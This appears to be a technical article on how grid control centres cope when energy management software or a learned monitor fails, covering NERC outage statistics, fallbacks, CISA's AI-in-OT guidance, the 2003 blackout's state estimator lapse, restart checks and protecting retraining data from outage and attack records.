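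A grid control centre monitors and controls its network with an energy management system (EMS), a set of programs that includes SCADA and the state estimator. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts the EMS failures that North American companies reported, and NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives later figures. The third column covers the state estimator and the program that uses its results to simulate the loss of a line or generator. Its values for 2018 to 2020 are calculated from the percentages and the three-year total that NERC published.

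| Year | Reported events | Loss of state estimator or loss simulation | All other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | about 48 | about 40 |
| 2019 | 74 | about 36 | about 38 |
| 2020 | 58 | about 19 | about 39 |
| 2023 | 33 | 6 | 27 |
| 2024 | 42 | 10 | 32 |

The total fell by a third between 2018 and 2020, but the number of other events hardly changed. In April 2019, a revised standard clarified that companies had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes. NERC thinks that many then stopped reporting partial failures, and the table is consistent with that. Losses of SCADA itself rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. A partial failure can badly impair a learned monitor, so the later totals understate the risk to it. The 2024 revision of NERC's guide to these failures, included in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024),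 notes that the reporting rule was still affecting the numbers.

The median outage lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. From 2020 to 2024, the average was 77 minutes, and NERC calculated that the systems were available 99.992% of the time. If that describes a typical system, it is down for about 42 minutes a year, or one average-length outage every 22 months.

These durations cover only outages long enough to report, not the much more common gaps of a few seconds. They become useful once an outage has lasted half an hour. About half of the outages that reached that point lasted at least another 30 minutes, so an operator should not count on the data coming back soon.

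None of the about 390 failures reported from 2018 to 2024 led to a loss of customer load, according to NERC's reports. This is good evidence that control rooms can cope without their main software for an hour. But with so few events, the true risk of losing load could still be almost 0.8% per event, and most of the outages probably happened on days when the grid had no other serious problem.

### What can take over

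Local automatic equipment is the quickest fallback. A protective relay that disconnects a faulted line, or a float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full, uses its own measurements and does not need the control centre. Each device handles only the situation its designers planned for, so somebody still has to look after the wider system.

For that, a utility can turn to a backup control centre, a neighbouring company or a second communication route. These fail together surprisingly often. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by a large US grid operator, summarises three cases in which a broken link between control centres left operators without a view of the grid:

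- Maintenance on a backup power supply shut down a firewall. Data stopped passing, although the encrypted connection between the centres was still active.
- A connection failed, and two communication servers each took over as the main one. Their databases no longer matched, and the EMS had to start again from scratch.
- A link deteriorated until it carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data.

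The companies moved staff to their alternate centres. PJM's lessons include keeping operators in the same building as the EMS servers, staffing the backup centre during routine operations, and using reliable heartbeat checks. NERC adds that the backup routes need separate firewalls and power supplies. Switching over is still a common enough problem that NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a new case study of a SCADA failover in June 2026, along with one on a telecommunications loss caused by poor oversight of a contractor.

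A second learned model is a poor fallback if it uses the same measurements, and so is a state estimator that has lost data from the same substations. A utility can check for this by listing every link, clock, power supply and program that the model needs, and crossing out any fallback that depends on any of them.

Crews can read instruments by hand and report by radio or telephone, but if four crews cover 40 sites and need half an hour for each, a full round takes five hours. This is too slow to replace a monitor that takes readings from every site each second, so a utility should decide beforehand which few sites need someone there all the time.

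In 2016, FERC, the US energy regulator, began a study with NERC and its regional bodies on how grid companies would restore power after a blackout if SCADA or the EMS had also failed. All eight participants said they could restore power. They would send field staff to read instruments and operate switches, and their first power stations could start without SCADA. Some also had a backup program that used separate data links to calculate whether generation matched demand. Restoration would take longer, especially in the later stages, when many companies have to coordinate.

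This is encouraging, but the companies were volunteers chosen partly for their competence, and the study relied on their plans and what they told the investigators. Judging by the recommendations, companies would probably run short of voice links able to carry far more calls than usual, batteries at substations, and food and shelter for the crews. PMU data and offline calculations could replace some of the missing analysis if the PMUs use a route that still works.

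Practice matters as much as equipment, and FERC and NERC both recommend drills in which the software is unavailable. NERC found that some responses in 2020 were slow because companies had not planned properly for remote work and split shifts. Power stations also need their own instructions. NERC's *RSTC Agenda* (2024) put forward for approval a guideline on running generating units during a complete loss of communications. A useful drill for a learned monitor is to switch it off without warning on a quiet day and time how long staff take to get the same information another way.

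### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells owners of critical infrastructure to:

- set thresholds for going back to systems without AI, for example when the AI's outputs are no longer good or safe enough;
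- make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved;
- add AI failures to their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI;
- record the AI's inputs and outputs, with time stamps.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

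The advice fits the four modes well but leaves the utility the difficult task of setting the thresholds, for which it gives no figures. Its example threshold is based on output quality, but outputs may look normal while half the inputs are frozen, so a monitor also needs thresholds for missing and old data. Human involvement has a similar weakness, because an operator who sees the same held values as the model has little basis for overruling it. Having the operator approve the model's proposals then adds delay but little safety.

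The document is guidance, and CISA only encourages owners to follow it. Grid companies face stricter rules for losing a whole control centre. FERC lists the relevant standard, EOP-008-2, among those it has approved under US federal law, which makes them mandatory and enforceable. A grid company may therefore be legally required to prepare for losing its control centre, but it largely decides for itself when to switch off a learned monitor. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, so they are unlikely to provide a rule for this soon.

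### A repair that left the tool switched off

Returning a tool to service can go wrong even after the original problem is fixed. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the US–Canadian task force, the regional grid coordinator's state estimator had stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 that afternoon because it lacked the correct status of an out-of-service line.

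An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, to look for the error. They corrected the line's status and had a good result by about one o'clock, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. An engineer noticed at about 2:40. By then another line had gone out of service, and the estimator failed again because it did not have that information either. It returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the grid.

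The blackout began when power lines sagged into overgrown trees, and the estimator did not cause it. But for most of the afternoon, the coordinator lacked the tool that could have warned it how vulnerable the grid had become. The estimator's input was wrong, and then a manual step in the repair left it idle. The estimator was not a learned model, but both failures could easily happen to one.

If separate software had run a simple check and raised an alarm whenever ten minutes passed without a new result, the staff would have known about the second failure by about 1:10, an hour and a half earlier than they did. Such an alarm should stay on while someone works on the model, even though it will be a nuisance.

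### Checks before automatic action resumes

Before returning a model to service, engineers first need to check the clock, because every check of a measurement's age depends on it. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company that replaced a failed GPS clock, configured the time service incorrectly and lost its SCADA system and EMS as a result. NERC recommends checking both the date and the time after any such change. If two servers have been running separately, engineers also need to decide which database is right before the model reads its recent history from either one.

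The backlog of late data can cause a second outage. Suppose a link that can carry twice the normal traffic has been down for an hour, and the substation has stored all the readings. If the substation sends the oldest data first, the first readings to arrive will be an hour old, and the link will take another hour to catch up. The model would have no current data during that time, although the link would look busy and healthy. The substation should therefore send live readings first and use the spare capacity to send the backlog with its original time stamps.

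An outage also affects the model's memory. A classifier with a sliding window can return to service once the window contains only real readings. A recurrent network must first clear the errors from its internal state, and resetting that state to zero is not always the quickest way. In the earlier example, the state took 25 samples to recover after the outage, but would have taken 29 if reset to zero. Better options are to start from a state saved in normal operation, or to run the recovered backlog through the network in order, which produces the state it would have had without the outage. A Kalman filter should keep the large uncertainty it has built up, so that it gives more weight to the first new readings.

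The model can then run alongside the fallback for a while, with no authority to act. Staff compare the two and look for false alarms, missing inputs and values that contradict each other. They can learn almost nothing from this trial about missed events, because at one burst per 1,000 hours, a one-hour trial has a 0.1% chance of including a burst. To test for missed bursts, a utility can feed a few recorded ones to a copy of the model that runs the same restored software and has its outputs disconnected from the valves.

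If the checks succeed, the monitor moves back through the modes in reverse order. It gives only advice at first, and an operator later restores automatic action as a separate, recorded step. After an intrusion, engineers should also compare the model's files and settings, and those of the equipment that supplies its data, with trusted copies before restoring control, even if data rates are good.

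### Keeping outage data out of retraining

An outage can damage a model long after the data return if the utility retrains it on records from that period. CISA advises owners to keep updating their models with new data, which is sensible because equipment and demand change. But a retraining program that treats every unlabelled hour as normal will also learn from the values used to fill gaps and from anything an attacker did during those gaps.

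Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on normal data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, then added recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal. The added samples equalled 1% to 10% of the original data. In a separate test, they added random noise to some of the normal samples. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the detectors.

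| Detector | Clean training data | Lowest score in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal components | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Adding just 1% of attack samples to the training data halved the LSTM's score and cut the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to 0.34. In a month of records, 1% is about seven hours, less than the 11.5 hours for which one company lost contact with a group of substations. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a new reading by its distance from similar ones in the training data, so a few attack samples there make later attacks of that kind appear normal. The scores of methods that summarise the data as a whole, such as principal components, changed much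 less. A utility that retrains often may reasonably prefer one of these methods, even if it scores slightly lower on clean data.

The study used one testbed and did not test gaps or filled values. Random noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues say that this result does not cover persistent errors, so it may not hold for a value frozen for an hour. Their test was also easier than real conditions may be, because they set every alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data. A utility may not have such data if the same outage affected all its records.

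A detector that updates itself continuously may learn held values as normal during the outage. If it tracks the normal level of a signal with a running average that gives each new reading a weight of 1%, 100 repeats of a held value move the average 63% of the way to that value. Learning should therefore stop as soon as the monitor enters the warning mode.

After an outage, the utility should keep the readings that did arrive, remove the filled values, store the mask, and hold the data back from retraining until someone has reviewed it. Deleting the whole period from the archive could discard the storms and faults a monitor most needs to learn, because outages often coincide with them. If there was an intrusion, the review should begin at the earliest suspected access, which may be weeks before the first missing reading. The utility can then test the retrained model against the old one on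 a fixed set of events recorded before that date, and keep the old model if the new one misses more of them.
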